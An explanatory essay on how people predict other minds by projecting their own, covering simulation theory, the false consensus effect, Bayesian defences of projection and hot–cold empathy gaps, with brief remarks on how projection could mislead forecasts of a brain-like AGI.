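# Projection bias, false consensus and empathy gaps in predicting other minds, including an AGI

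## How people predict another mind by using their own

People often predict what others will want, know, feel or do. Psychologists and philosophers call this ability mind-reading, or theory of mind. One common method is mental simulation, in which a person imagines being in the other's position, notices their own reaction, and predicts that the other will react the same way. Simulation takes little effort and often works because people are alike in many ways, but its errors tend to overstate how much the other person resembles the predictor.

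A host cooking a curry for a new colleague has to decide how many chillies to put in. First, the host imagines the colleague sitting down to the dish. Second, the host judges by their own tastes that about six chillies would be right. Third, the host attributes that judgment to the colleague, who is the *target* (the agent whose choice, belief or feeling someone is predicting). Fourth, the host remembers the colleague wincing at a mild salsa and reduces the number to three. The third step is an instance of social projection, which means attributing one's own traits, values or states to other agents, with or without good reason. Only the fourth step uses information about how this colleague differs from the host.

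*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) combines these steps into two judgments. People predict how they themselves would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for the ways they think that person differs from them. In one experiment, students read about three hikers who went without food for several days. When asked to imagine what the hikers thought and felt, 79% of the students mentioned mentally changing places with them.

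In a follow-up, 139 undergraduates read about either Tom, who had gone through testicular cancer, or Sheila, whose son nearly died at birth. The students then rated how far they had put themselves in the protagonist's place, from −3 (not at all) to +3 (it was the main strategy). Women reading about Tom averaged +1.27 and men reading about Sheila +0.98. Those ratings were lower than for a protagonist of the student's own sex, but still well above the midpoint, even though these readers could never have the experience described. About half the students could name something similar in their own lives, such as a serious flu or a professor's unfair grading. The students gave these self-reports after being told to imagine someone else's feelings, so the reports are better evidence of what people believe they are doing than of how they actually think.

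### Simulation or theory

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal turned the everyday idea into a philosophical theory in two 1986 papers, and Alvin Goldman also championed it early on. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Gordon co-wrote, explains the core of the theory. To predict a chess opponent's next move, a player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, then uses the same decision-making process as for real choices, but runs it "off-line", so that it produces a decision without an action. The player then attributes the decision to the opponent, and needs no general knowledge of human psychology at any step.

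The rival view is called theory-theory. It holds that people have a largely unconscious theory of how minds work and derive their predictions from its laws. One such law might be that if someone wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide to take that action. Some theory-theorists think children build up these laws from evidence, much as scientists do, and others think the core is innate. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two views to two ways an engineer can predict how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. Theory-theory is like working it out from aerodynamics, and simulation theory is like building a model and testing it, with the predictor's own mind as the model.

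Daniel Dennett thought there was no real contrast between simulating another mind and using a theory about it. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and wonder what I will do when the wind blows, he argued, whatever comes to mind depends on my knowledge of physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to have your beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that simulating a bridge does take a theory because a bridge is radically unlike a person, but that a simulator who is relevantly similar to the target can just run the same process. Frank Jackson objected that the simulator must at least assume this similarity, which brings back a piece of theory. Simulationists answer that the similarity only has to exist, and the simulator doesn't have to assume it.

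That answer saves the theory, but if people can simulate a target without checking that it resembles them, they can also simulate one that doesn't, and the result will come to mind just as easily.

Heal herself set limits on the method. If we know that someone wants sushi and believes a certain restaurant will deliver it, we can simulate their decision to call the restaurant. But we can't simulate the effects of a drug they have taken, because the drug acts on the mind directly rather than by giving it reasons. We need information about the drug to predict those effects. Many theorists have settled on some hybrid of simulation and theory. The curry example fits a hybrid well enough, since the host simulates up to the last step and then reasons about the salsa.

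Simulationists also disagree about how a predictor attributes a simulated state to the target. In Goldman's version, the predictor simulates a state, identifies it by introspection, and judges that the target is in it. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, finds this needlessly laborious. He proposes that the brain uses the same inputs for self and other by default and changes them only when there is a reason to, such as a failed prediction. He compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last and encodes only the differences. Suppose a man absorbed in his phone walks straight into a puddle. An onlooker has been treating the puddle as a fact available to everyone, and thinks about the man not knowing it was there only after his surprising step. If Gordon is right, people project by default and need effort only to correct the projection. He thinks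 this served small, close-knit groups well but would need far more correction for people from distant cultures.

### Keeping one's own states out

Goldman pointed out that a simulation gives the right answer only if the predictor excludes any of their own mental states that the target does not share. He called this quarantining. To choose for the colleague, the host has to imagine the meal without their own fondness for spicy food, and people find it hard to suppress a preference they actually have. When quarantining fails, the predictor attributes their own state to the target.

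According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulation theorists count such egocentric errors as evidence for their view, because people who use their own minds to predict others should make these errors. *Is egocentric bias evidence for simulation theory* (2011) argues that rival theory-theorists can explain the same errors by supposing that people take shortcuts and treat their own beliefs as evidence of what others believe, which to some extent they are. That seems a fair reply, so egocentric errors show how far predictions are biased toward the predictor but not which mental process causes the bias.

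People's reliance on their own perspective is easy to demonstrate. Schroeder, in *The Ordinary and Extraordinary Struggle of Social Life*, describes an experiment in which a participant and a "director" faced each other across a set of boxes, some of them open only on the participant's side. The director asked for the smallest truck. Only the participant could see the smallest one, so the correct response was to move the second-smallest. Among children, 51% reached for the wrong truck, compared with 21% of adults. Adults made the mistake more often when they had a second task to think about.

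### Anchoring and adjustment

Adults in such experiments often look first at the object only they can see, and only afterwards at the one the director must mean. Findings like this led Epley, Keysar and colleagues to propose a more exact account of how people correct themselves, in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004). They borrowed Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's idea of anchoring and adjustment, in which people make an estimate by starting from some value and moving away from it, usually not far enough. In their account, people predicting another mind start from their own view, move slightly away from it, and check whether the new position could plausibly be the target's. They repeat this until they reach a plausible position, then stop. Five experiments tested parts of this account.

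In the first, 70 students read short stories about a man named Tom and heard the messages he left on friends' answering machines. In one message, Tom tells his friend Steve that a comedian is so hilarious he has to be seen to be believed. Half the students had read that Tom loved the show and half that he hated it, but all heard the same recording. One group judged what Tom meant. The other predicted how a listener such as Steve, who knew nothing of Tom's evening, would take the message. On a scale from −1 (sincere) to +1 (sarcastic), students judging Tom's meaning averaged +0.61 when the story described a bad experience and −0.52 when it described a good one. Students predicting the listener's interpretation knew they had to discount what they had read, but they averaged +0.34 and −0.27, which means they discounted about half of it.

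If adjustment is a series of steps, it should take time. In the second experiment, 96 students made similar predictions, some at their own pace and some within three seconds.

| Students predicting that the listener would hear sarcasm | After a bad story | After a good story |
|---|---|---|
| At leisure | 50% | 45% |
| Hurried | 66% | 28% |

The five-point gap in the unhurried group was not statistically significant, so people who took their time nearly removed the bias. Hurried students also took longer to predict that the listener would disagree with them (1,013 milliseconds) than to predict that the listener would agree (820 milliseconds).

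Offering a prize for accuracy also improved estimates. Students who tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, estimated how many tasters without that information could tell them apart. The average guess was 64.8%, but it fell to 54.4% when the most accurate estimate would win a $50 gift certificate. That was close to the 50% who succeeded in a separate test. The fourth experiment is the weakest of the set. Students nodded or shook their heads while predicting how many people would hear a hidden message in a Queen song played backwards. The nodders' estimates stayed closer to their own experience, as the account implies, but the result rests on a modest interaction among 53 people, and neither of the two differences behind it was significant alone.

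The fifth study examined why people stop adjusting away from their own reading too soon. Some students estimated what percentage of readers would take an ambiguous e-mail as sincere, and others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. After a bad story, the average estimate was 60.8% and the plausible range was 59.3% to 73.2%. After a good story, the estimate was 78.1% and the range was 64.1% to 78.3%. Both estimates were near the end of the range closest to the predictor's own reading, which suggests that people stopped adjusting once their answer seemed plausible.

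### The projection weight

A single formula can describe where such predictions end up:

**prediction = (1 − w) × target's true answer + w × own answer**

Here *w* is the projection weight, the share of the prediction that comes from the predictor's own answer. At *w* = 0 the predictor gets the target exactly right, and at *w* = 1 the predictor reports their own answer. Suppose the colleague would like two chillies, the host would like six, and *w* is 0.25. The host predicts 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. The error equals *w* times the difference between the two people's answers, here 0.25 × 4, or one chilli too many. Because the error depends on that difference, someone who projects only a little can still be badly wrong about a very different target, while even heavy projection causes no error if the target agrees with the predictor.

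One can sometimes estimate *w* without knowing the true answer. In the experiment with Tom's messages, the uninformed listener hears the same recording whichever story the student has read, so the true answer is the same in both cases and subtracting one prediction from the other cancels it out. The predictions differed by 0.61 (+0.34 versus −0.27) and the students' own readings by 1.13 (+0.61 versus −0.52), so *w* is about 0.61/1.13, or 0.54. This is a rough estimate from a three-point scale, and it applies only to that task. The experiments on hurry and prize money show that *w* varies with circumstances, so a single value for people in general is unlikely.

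The formula also describes only the outcome of a prediction, not the mental process behind it. Epley and colleagues argue that people do not average two quantities in their heads, since averaging should have put the estimates in the e-mail experiment near the middle of the plausible range, but they fell at its edge. The formula leaves out errors that do not come from a pull toward the self, such as when a predictor starts from a stereotype or exaggerates how different an opponent is.

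A predictor's own answer depends on their values and tastes, their present state, and their knowledge, and each can carry over into a prediction about someone else. Values and tastes, such as a host's liking for spicy food, lie behind the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who reject it. A host who cooks on a full stomach may misjudge what a hungry guest will want, which is a small case of the hot–cold empathy gap. The host also knows which chillies are very hot and may forget that the guest doesn't, which is an instance of the curse of knowledge.

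All the targets so far have been people, for whom Heal and Goldman's condition of relevant similarity mostly holds. Whether it holds for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, depends on how the AGI works inside. A brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI that learns and is motivated by algorithms similar to those of the human brain, would have some claim to meet the condition. Projection could still mislead people if the AGI's values were close to ours but not the same. By the formula, the error is small when the two agents' answers differ only slightly, but agents with nearly the same values may still choose very differently in some situations. A forecaster who predicts such an AGI by asking what they would do in its place may see the likeness and stop adjusting too early.

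## Assuming that others share one's values and choices

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, named the effect and tested it in four studies of Stanford undergraduates. In the first, 320 students each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice between two actions. In one story, a shopper filmed praising a supermarket's produce must decide whether to let the store use the film in a television commercial. In another, a driver caught speeding can pay a $20 fine by post or contest it in court, where errors in the summons might help. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would take each option, then made their own choice. In all four stories, students who chose an option thought it was more common than did those who rejected it. On average, students who chose the first option estimated that 65.7% of their peers would choose it, while the others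 estimated 48.5%.

A gap like this can appear even when neither group is right. In the speeding story, 46% of the students said they would pay the fine. Those who would pay estimated the share at 71.8%, and those who would go to court estimated it at 51.7%, so both groups guessed too high. People can also show the effect without thinking they are in the majority. A man who would walk a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he probably finds the idea less strange than his neighbours do.

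In the second study, 80 students described themselves on 35 points, from shyness to a taste for brown bread, and estimated how many college students fitted each description. One question became unusable partway through. On 32 of the other 34, students who fitted a description gave higher estimates than those who didn't, as predicted, but the difference was significant for only half of the 34, even at the lenient 10% level. Supporters of women's liberation estimated that 57.3% of students supported it, while non-supporters estimated 33.4%. There were no significant differences for everyday activities such as playing tennis or watching television.

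The last two studies, which are the most famous, involved a request to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". In the third study, 104 students only imagined the request. In the fourth, an experimenter actually asked 80 students, who could refuse without losing their course credit.

| Sign and situation | Share who agreed | Agreers' estimate of that share | Refusers' estimate | Gap in points |
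|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat at Joe's", imagined | 53% | 64.6% | 31.2% | 33.4 |
| "Repent", imagined | 51% | 58.3% | 29.7% | 28.6 |
| "Eat at Joe's", real | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% | 17.5 |
| "Repent", real | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% | 40.2 |

In every row, both groups thought most people would choose as they had. Only 12 students refused the real "Eat at Joe's" sign, so the smaller gap in that row is uncertain. The real request still rules out the idea that people project only when nothing depends on their choice.

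Ross and colleagues also found that people inferred more about character from choices unlike their own. Students who had faced the real request rated two supposed earlier participants, one who had agreed and one who had refused, on eight traits such as shyness and cooperativeness. The researchers measured how far the ratings departed from "average" in either direction. Students who had refused gave more extreme ratings to the person who agreed (139.7) than to the person who refused (106.8). Students who had agreed gave the two about equally extreme ratings (120.1 and 125.3). A refuser who thinks that hardly anyone would wear the sign needs a special explanation for a person who does, such as an unusual personality. Consistent with this, the difference in trait ratings was no longer significant in the sandwich-board studies once the researchers allowed for how common each student thought the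 two choices were. In two of the four stories, however, some of the difference remained.

This second finding suggests why people can keep projecting after a wrong prediction. An observer who sees someone choose differently can attribute the choice to that person's odd character and still believe that people in general would choose as the observer did.

### The size of the effect

The gap between the two groups' predictions also gives an estimate of the projection weight *w*, by the same subtraction as with Tom's messages. If choosing an option counts as 100% and rejecting it as 0%, the groups' own answers are 100 points apart, so the 17.2-point gap in the four stories gives a *w* of about 0.17. The sandwich-board studies give about 0.3.

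A 1985 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Brian Mullen and colleagues covered 115 tests from 23 studies, according to *False Consensus Effect* by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári. The average correlation between people's own positions and their estimates of other people's positions was a moderate 0.31, which means that a person's own choice accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in estimates. The effect was larger when people answered only a few questions and when they gave their estimates before their own choices.

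*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which repeated well-known psychology experiments in many laboratories, tested two of the original stories on far more people. In the supermarket story, with 7,205 participants, those who would sign the release estimated on average that 69.2% of others would sign, while those who would not sign estimated 43.4%. In the speeding story, with 7,827 participants, the corresponding estimates were 72.5% and 48.8%. The gaps of about 26 and 24 points were larger than the original 18 and 20, whereas several other effects in the project shrank to half their original size or less. Both stories had already produced clear gaps in 1977, so these figures probably overstate the effect for an average question. The results leave little doubt that the gap exists, but they don't show what causes it or whether it is a mistake.

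### Proposed causes

One explanation is selective exposure. People mostly know others who share their background and interests, so someone who generalises from acquaintances will overestimate agreement even without thinking about themselves. Some experimental evidence supports this. Zubrod and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Luzsa and Mayr in which people overestimated public support for their own views after seeing news feeds that mostly agreed with them and displayed many "likes".

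Proto and Sgroi (2011), in *False Consensus in Economic Agents*, looked for the effect in easily observed traits. They asked 154 students at the University of Warwick about themselves and their fellow students, and paid a £5 bonus if a randomly chosen answer came within 10% of the truth. Happier students gave higher estimates of average happiness, and heavier students gave higher estimates of average weight, although they saw other students every day. The results were less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Taller men gave higher estimates for the tallest tenth of men, but not significantly higher estimates of average male height, and students' own politics did not significantly predict where they placed the average student politically.

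Proto and Sgroi suggest that people learn from friends who resemble them and then forget that they chose those friends. A friend's opinion is reasonable evidence about the public, but people go wrong when they count ten like-minded friends as ten independent pieces of evidence.

Another explanation is that people who answer differently have often understood the question differently. A student reading the supermarket story has to imagine the interviewer, the camera crew and the eventual commercial. Signing will seem both attractive and normal to a student who pictures a friendly crew and a tasteful commercial, but neither to one who pictures something embarrassing. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) tested this idea in four studies. The effect was larger for questions that left more room for interpretation, and larger for a general version of a question than for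 a specific one. People who made different choices had also interpreted the options differently, and people who were led to interpret them the same way tended to choose alike. On this account, predictors overlook that another person may be imagining a different situation, so two people with the same values could still mispredict each other.

A third possible explanation is that people are motivated to believe their choices are sensible and normal, particularly after a failure or an insult to their self-esteem. If people adjusted their estimates to justify a choice they had just made, the effect should be larger when they choose before estimating, but Mullen's meta-analysis did not support that prediction. Some experiments have found that threats to self-esteem strengthen the effect. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, accept those results but doubt that motivation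 is necessary. In their own data, the effect was just as strong after they allowed for people's tendency to attribute desirable traits to themselves and everybody else.

The wording of a question can also create an apparent bias. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, suggest that people estimate a percentage by recalling acquaintances who fit the description, and usually miss some. Suppose half of everyone's acquaintances smoke, and people recall only 80% of those they try to think of. A smoker asked how many people smoke will say 40%. A non-smoker asked how many people *don't* smoke will also say 40%, which implies that 60% do. The smoker therefore seems to think smoking is rarer than the non-smoker does. Psychologists call this pattern, the opposite of false consensus, false uniqueness, and here it comes entirely from the wording of the questions.

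Galesic and colleagues found such reversals when they asked 104 people about ten characteristics in three different formats. The most striking reversal involved people who had lacked money for food in the past year, but only about 19 participants were in that group, or about six per format. The explanation also can't account for the original results. Ross and colleagues asked for both percentages and required them to add up to 100, and in that format the missed smokers and missed non-smokers cancel out. In Galesic and colleagues' model, this leaves only the effect of any real difference between the people smokers know and the people non-smokers know. In their data, such differences closely tracked the estimates people gave for the whole country, which supports selective exposure.

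These causes are compatible, and several probably operate at once, but a predictor must correct for them differently. Someone whose acquaintances are unrepresentative needs a better sample, while someone who has misread the situation needs to know how the target sees it.

### One's own choice as evidence

In 1989, the psychologist Robyn Dawes challenged the word "false" in "false consensus". He argued that a person's own choice is a sample of one from the population, and that a rational person should use it like any other sample of one. People who choose differently therefore have different evidence and should reach different estimates, even if both reason well. Dawes (1999) noted that correlation is symmetric, so if a choice's popularity helps to predict whether a person makes it, that person's choice also helps to predict its popularity.

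Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how large the difference should be. Suppose a student has no idea how many others would wear the sandwich board, and treats every percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely (a uniform prior). The student then notices that they themselves would wear it. That would be four times as likely in a population where 80% would wear it as in one where 20% would, so the higher percentages gain probability and the lower ones lose it. With *p* as the share who would wear the board, each value of *p* now has a weight proportional to *p*, and the new estimate is the weighted average:

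**∫ p × p dp ÷ ∫ p dp = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3**

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. By the same reasoning, a student who would refuse should estimate that 1/3 of students would agree. Two rational students who know nothing else, one who would agree and one who would refuse, will therefore differ by 33 points. When Ross and colleagues had students imagine being asked to wear a sandwich board, those who said they would agree estimated 61.4% on average, and those who said they would refuse estimated 30.4%. With the real request, the figures were 62.2% and 33.0%. By this measure, students in the most famous demonstration of false consensus projected slightly less than rational people with no other information would.

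But people usually do have other information. The general rule is:

**estimate = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)**

Here *n* is the number of people whose choices a person knows, including their own, and *k* is the number of them who chose the option. Suppose a student also knows the choices of 20 randomly selected others, 10 of whom would wear the board and 10 of whom would not. If the student would wear it, *k* is 11 and *n* is 21, so the estimate is (11 + 1)/(21 + 2) = 12/23, or 52.2%. If the student would not, *k* is 10 and the estimate is 11/23, or 47.8%. The justified gap is now about 4 percentage points, down from 33.

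That gap is the same however the 20 others split. If *m* is the number of other people one knows about, the gap is always 1/(*m* + 3), and this is the largest projection weight that Dawes's argument can justify from a uniform prior. By this rough measure, the average gap of 17.2 points in the original stories would be rational for students whose knowledge of their peers was equivalent to knowing the choices of about three random people. That seems low for undergraduates living among other undergraduates, although few of them would have had much experience of supermarket commercials. The rational gap also depends on the prior. People's own choices should move them less if they already had good reason to think that opinion was evenly divided, and more if they thought people nearly always agree on such matters.

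*A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* (Vanberg, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Two tourists who know nothing about the local food must choose between two dishes. Some unknown fact about people like them makes one dish more appealing, and each tourist independently feels drawn to that dish with probability *p*. A tourist drawn to dish A should expect the other to be drawn to it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which covers the case where both are drawn to the more appealing dish and the case where neither is. If *p* is 0.8, this probability is 0.68. The tourist should even think it more likely than not that the other expects them to choose A. The tourists' choices and beliefs will therefore be correlated even though neither tourist is biased.

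Projection can also make people more accurate, as Stephen Hoch argued in 1987. Krueger and Clement illustrate this with four film actors. Suppose that 70% of filmgoers like actors A and B, 30% like C and D, and people's likes are independent of one another. Most people will then agree with the majority more often than not. 65% of filmgoers have tastes that correlate positively with the actors' popularity, and only 8% have tastes that correlate negatively. A filmgoer who likes C and assumes that most others do too will be wrong, but people who can't tell which of their opinions are unusual will usually do better by assuming that none of them are.

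### Projection beyond the evidence

Krueger and Clement accepted that some projection is reasonable and tested whether people project more than that. They called the excess the "truly false consensus effect". For each person, they subtracted the actual percentage of people who agreed with each item from the person's estimate, then checked whether the errors were higher on items the person agreed with.

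A filmgoer who likes actors A, B and C but not D might estimate their popularity at 80%, 80%, 80% and 20%. The errors are then +10, +10 and +50 points for the three liked actors and −10 for D, so the correlation between liking and error is 0.66. With more cautious estimates of 60%, 60%, 60% and 40%, the correlation would be −0.17, which indicates too little projection. Chance can skew the correlation for any one set of items, but people who projected only as much as their evidence justified would have correlations that averaged about zero.

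In the first experiment, 122 students at Brown University said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry". They then estimated how many adults in general would agree, and the researchers compared these estimates with national figures. On all 40 statements, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. The correlation between students' own answers and their errors averaged 0.16, small but clearly above zero. Warning students about the bias, showing them the correct figure after each estimate, or doing both did not significantly reduce it.

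This experiment also supported Hoch's argument. The students' estimates correlated only weakly with the true figures (0.07), and the correlation fell to 0.01 once the researchers controlled for the students' own answers. Nearly all of what little accuracy they had therefore came from projection. But students whose answers were typical of the public projected no more than students whose answers were unusual, so students seemed not to know how typical their own answers were.

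The second experiment compared the influence of a student's own answer with that of one other student's. The 97 participants said whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and learned how another student, supposedly drawn at random, had answered. When the two disagreed, each participant knew of one person on each side, so their estimates should have been about the same whichever side they were on. But those who agreed with the statement estimated agreement at 58.9%, and those who disagreed estimated it at 47.2%. Overall, a participant's own answer moved the estimate by 21 points and the other student's answer moved it by less than 10. Participants readily predicted that the other student would overestimate agreement with that student's own answer, but they didn't correct for the same tendency in themselves.

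The third experiment came closest to the worked example above. Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then asked the students to suppose that they had met one participant who had agreed, then three, then 20. At first, students who would have worn the sign themselves gave estimates 19.8 points higher than students who would have refused. After the students imagined meeting 20 participants who had all agreed, the difference was still 14.9 points. Krueger and Clement put the justified difference at 4.55 points, counting the student's own choice as one of the 20. Counting it as a twenty-first gives 4.35 points.

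That leaves about ten points that Dawes's argument does not explain. Part of the excess may come from a general distrust of samples. After hearing that all 20 participants had agreed, students who would have worn the sign estimated agreement at only 66.7%, and those who would have refused estimated it at 51.8%, when the formula gives more than 90%. Another 97 students were also too cautious on a matching question about drawing chips from an urn. After 20 blue chips in a row, they estimated that 83.6% of the chips were blue, when the correct answer was 95.5%.

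But caution about samples can't easily explain why the students' own choices influenced their estimates so much. After a single blue chip, three-quarters of the urn group stayed at 50%, although the correct estimate had risen to 67%. People ignore a single chip and largely ignore a single stranger's choice, yet they shift their estimates a great deal in response to their own. Krueger and Clement conclude that projection only looks like sound statistical reasoning. When people know only their own choice, their estimates are close to correct, but their method would give the same answer whatever else they knew.

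The economists Engelmann and Strobel obtained a different result in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given* (2000). They paid people for accurate estimates and, in half of the rounds, showed them the real choices of other participants. In those rounds, people gave their own choice less weight than they should have.

In *The False Consensus Effect* (2004), Engelmann and Strobel then made the information slightly harder to use. They put 128 students in Bonn into groups of four and gave each student 10 euros. Any member could choose a lottery, which took 2 euros from everyone in the group and gave 10 euros to one of them at random. The students then guessed how many of the 12 people in three other groups had chosen the lottery, and an exact guess earned 15 euros. Some students were told how many lotteries their own group had chosen.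 Others saw only their own winnings and had to work out the number from those. For instance, a student who had chosen the lottery and finished with 16 euros could deduce that exactly one other member had too.

All but one of the groups showed the reverse of a false consensus effect when the students could read the number, but every group showed the effect when they had to deduce it. Engelmann and Strobel infer that people aren't especially attached to their own choice but fail to use information that takes some effort to find.

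This is hard to reconcile fully with Krueger and Clement, whose students could read the other people's choices without any deduction and still projected too much. One difference is that those choices were hypothetical or supposed and nobody was paid for accuracy, whereas the students in Bonn were guessing for money about people in the same room. Money alone doesn't seem to prevent excess projection, since the students who had to deduce the number could win the same 15 euros and still projected too much. Most plausibly, excess projection shrinks when people have clear, believable evidence about others in front of them. They seldom have it outside the laboratory, and Warwick students overprojected their weight despite seeing one another every day.

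### The same-population condition

Dawes's defence holds only if the predictor and the target come from the same population, a condition that is easy to miss when the participants are all students at one university. In Vanberg's formal statement, the traits that determine behaviour must come from a common distribution that the predictor doesn't know. Learning about oneself is evidence about the distribution that produced the target only when this condition is met. In terms of the urn, a blue chip is evidence about the other chips in that urn but not about those in a second urn that somebody filled separately.

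In practice, a predictor may be unsure whether a target belongs to the same population. Let *s* be the probability that it does, and suppose that the predictor otherwise knows nothing and would guess 1/2. Someone who would choose the option should then estimate:

**s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/2**

Someone who would reject it should replace 2/3 with 1/3. The justified gap between the two estimates is *s*/3. It is 33 percentage points when the target certainly comes from the same population, about 17 when there is an even chance of that, and zero when the target certainly comes from an unrelated one. A record of the target's choices would shrink the gap further, as the 20 other students did.

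People seem to respond to group membership to some extent, since an earlier study by Krueger and Zeiger found that people projected too much onto their own gender but not onto the other. However, sharing a visible category is only a rough guide to whether two agents' choices have the same sources. A Stanford student's willingness to wear the sign may be better evidence about a stranger abroad with a similar temperament than about a very different classmate. For an AGI, *s* would depend on how much of what produces human choices also produced the AGI's.

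## Predicting desires and emotions from one's present state

Dawes's defence of projection requires the predictor and the target to come from the same population. A person's future self meets that condition about as well as any target could. People still mispredict what they will want, because wants depend on temporary states such as hunger, pain and fear. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) gives the example of diners who finish a huge meal, announce that they will skip breakfast, and eat their usual breakfast the next morning.

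Psychologists call this error a hot–cold empathy gap. "Hot" states include hunger, pain, fear and craving, while a person in a "cold" state is calm and comfortable. The error can occur in either direction, since a hungry shopper also misjudges what they will want after eating. Economists use a broader term, projection bias, for any case in which people overestimate how similar their tastes in another state will be to their present tastes.

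### A formula for mispredicting oneself

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, expressed projection bias as a formula. By a person's state they mean whatever affects how much the person values something, apart from the thing itself. Hunger is a state, and so are addiction, mood and being used to a certain standard of living. In the simple version of their model, a person in one state predicts how much they will value something in another state as follows:

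**predicted utility = (1 − α) × true utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state**

Economists use "utility" to mean how much someone values a thing. The strength of projection bias is written as α (alpha), which runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the person's prediction is correct, and at 1 they expect to feel exactly as they do now.

Suppose a meal is worth 10 to someone when they are hungry and 2 when they are full, and α is 0.4. While full, they predict that tonight's dinner will be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If a restaurant offers the dinner in advance for 8, they will turn it down, although they would pay 8 once they were hungry. While hungry, they predict that a meal eaten on a full stomach will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, and may order too much. In both cases they know which way their appetite will change but underestimate how much.

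The formula has the same form as the one for the projection weight *w*, but α measures how strongly a person's present state influences their prediction about themselves.

Loewenstein and his co-authors use this simple version for convenience and don't think it holds in general. With a single α, a person who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine would have to be equally bad at imagining thirst and a craving for cocaine. Their more general claim is that predictions fall somewhere between present tastes and true future tastes. The one possible exception they know of is noise. People seem to expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated, so they get even the direction of the change wrong.

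Projection bias can skew behaviour in one direction even when a person's moods vary at random. Someone with one chance to buy a sports car is as likely to pass up a car they would have enjoyed as to buy one they will regret. But most people have many chances to buy and find it hard to undo a purchase. Sooner or later they will visit the showroom on a day when they overvalue the car, so on average they buy too much.

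The model may also explain why smokers so often try to quit and fail. When cravings are weak, a smoker expects cigarettes will always be this easy to resist and decides to quit. When a strong craving comes, the smoker expects it to last and gives up the attempt. Schilbach (2020) notes in his lecture slides, *Psychology and Economics*, that 41% of smokers in 2000 stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7% managed more than three months. He points out that simple impatience is a poor explanation, because withdrawal is usually worst at the start, and an impatient person would not go through the worst part and then give up.

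### Snacks, coats and coffee mugs

Hunger is a demanding test because adults have had thousands of chances to learn how it affects them. Read and van Leeuwen offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They relied on the time of day to make people hungry or full, approaching them either just after lunch or late in the afternoon and promising to bring the snack a week later at one of those two times. Each person chose in advance between healthy snacks (apples and bananas) and unhealthy ones (chocolate bars, crisps and nuts).

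| Share choosing an unhealthy snack | To eat when hungry | To eat when full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose while full | 56% | 26% |

Counts elsewhere in the paper differ by two points for the 42% and 56% groups, which changes nothing important. People allowed for their future hunger, since they chose more unhealthy snacks for the late afternoon whether or not they were hungry when choosing. But their present hunger also affected their choices, when it should not have.

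These figures give a rough estimate of α. Suppose that people whose state would be the same in a week chose what they really wanted, so that the true shares are 78% for hungry people and 26% for full ones, a difference of 52 points. The share among full people choosing for a hungry afternoon was 22 points below 78%, which gives an α of about 0.42 (22/52). The share among hungry people choosing for a full stomach was 16 points above 26%, which gives about 0.31 (16/52). Both estimates are rough because they use percentages of people rather than utilities.

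A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again on the spot, and most people who had picked fruit changed their minds. Even among people who were full on both occasions, 62% of the 37 who had chosen fruit switched to something unhealthy. Their state had not changed, so an empathy gap can't explain the switch. Read and van Leeuwen think that people impose self-control on their future selves that they won't impose on their present selves, like a smoker who promises to quit after one last cigarette.

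The advance choices are harder to interpret because they mix a forecast of what people will want with a resolution about what they should eat. Comparing hungry people's advance choices with full people's removes the effect of resolutions if both groups make resolutions equally often. But hungry people may be less inclined to make them, and the design cannot rule that out.

Shopping records provide evidence from outside the laboratory. If people who order a coat on a freezing day overestimate how much they will want it later, they should send more coats back. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) estimated that cold-weather items ordered from catalogues were 3.95% more likely to be returned when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower. Schilbach describes a similar 2015 study by Busse and colleagues, in which people bought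 more convertibles in good weather and more four-wheel drives in bad weather, and were also more likely to return them.

The returns are the important part of this evidence because people who bought a coat only because a cold day reminded them that they needed one should keep it. But people may also shop less carefully in extreme weather, which could lead to returns too. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* found that stores sold more air conditioners on hot days and that buyers searched less intensively on those days, and it argues that memory and attention can explain the pattern. The catalogue result fits projection bias, and its modest size is believable, but it does not isolate the cause.

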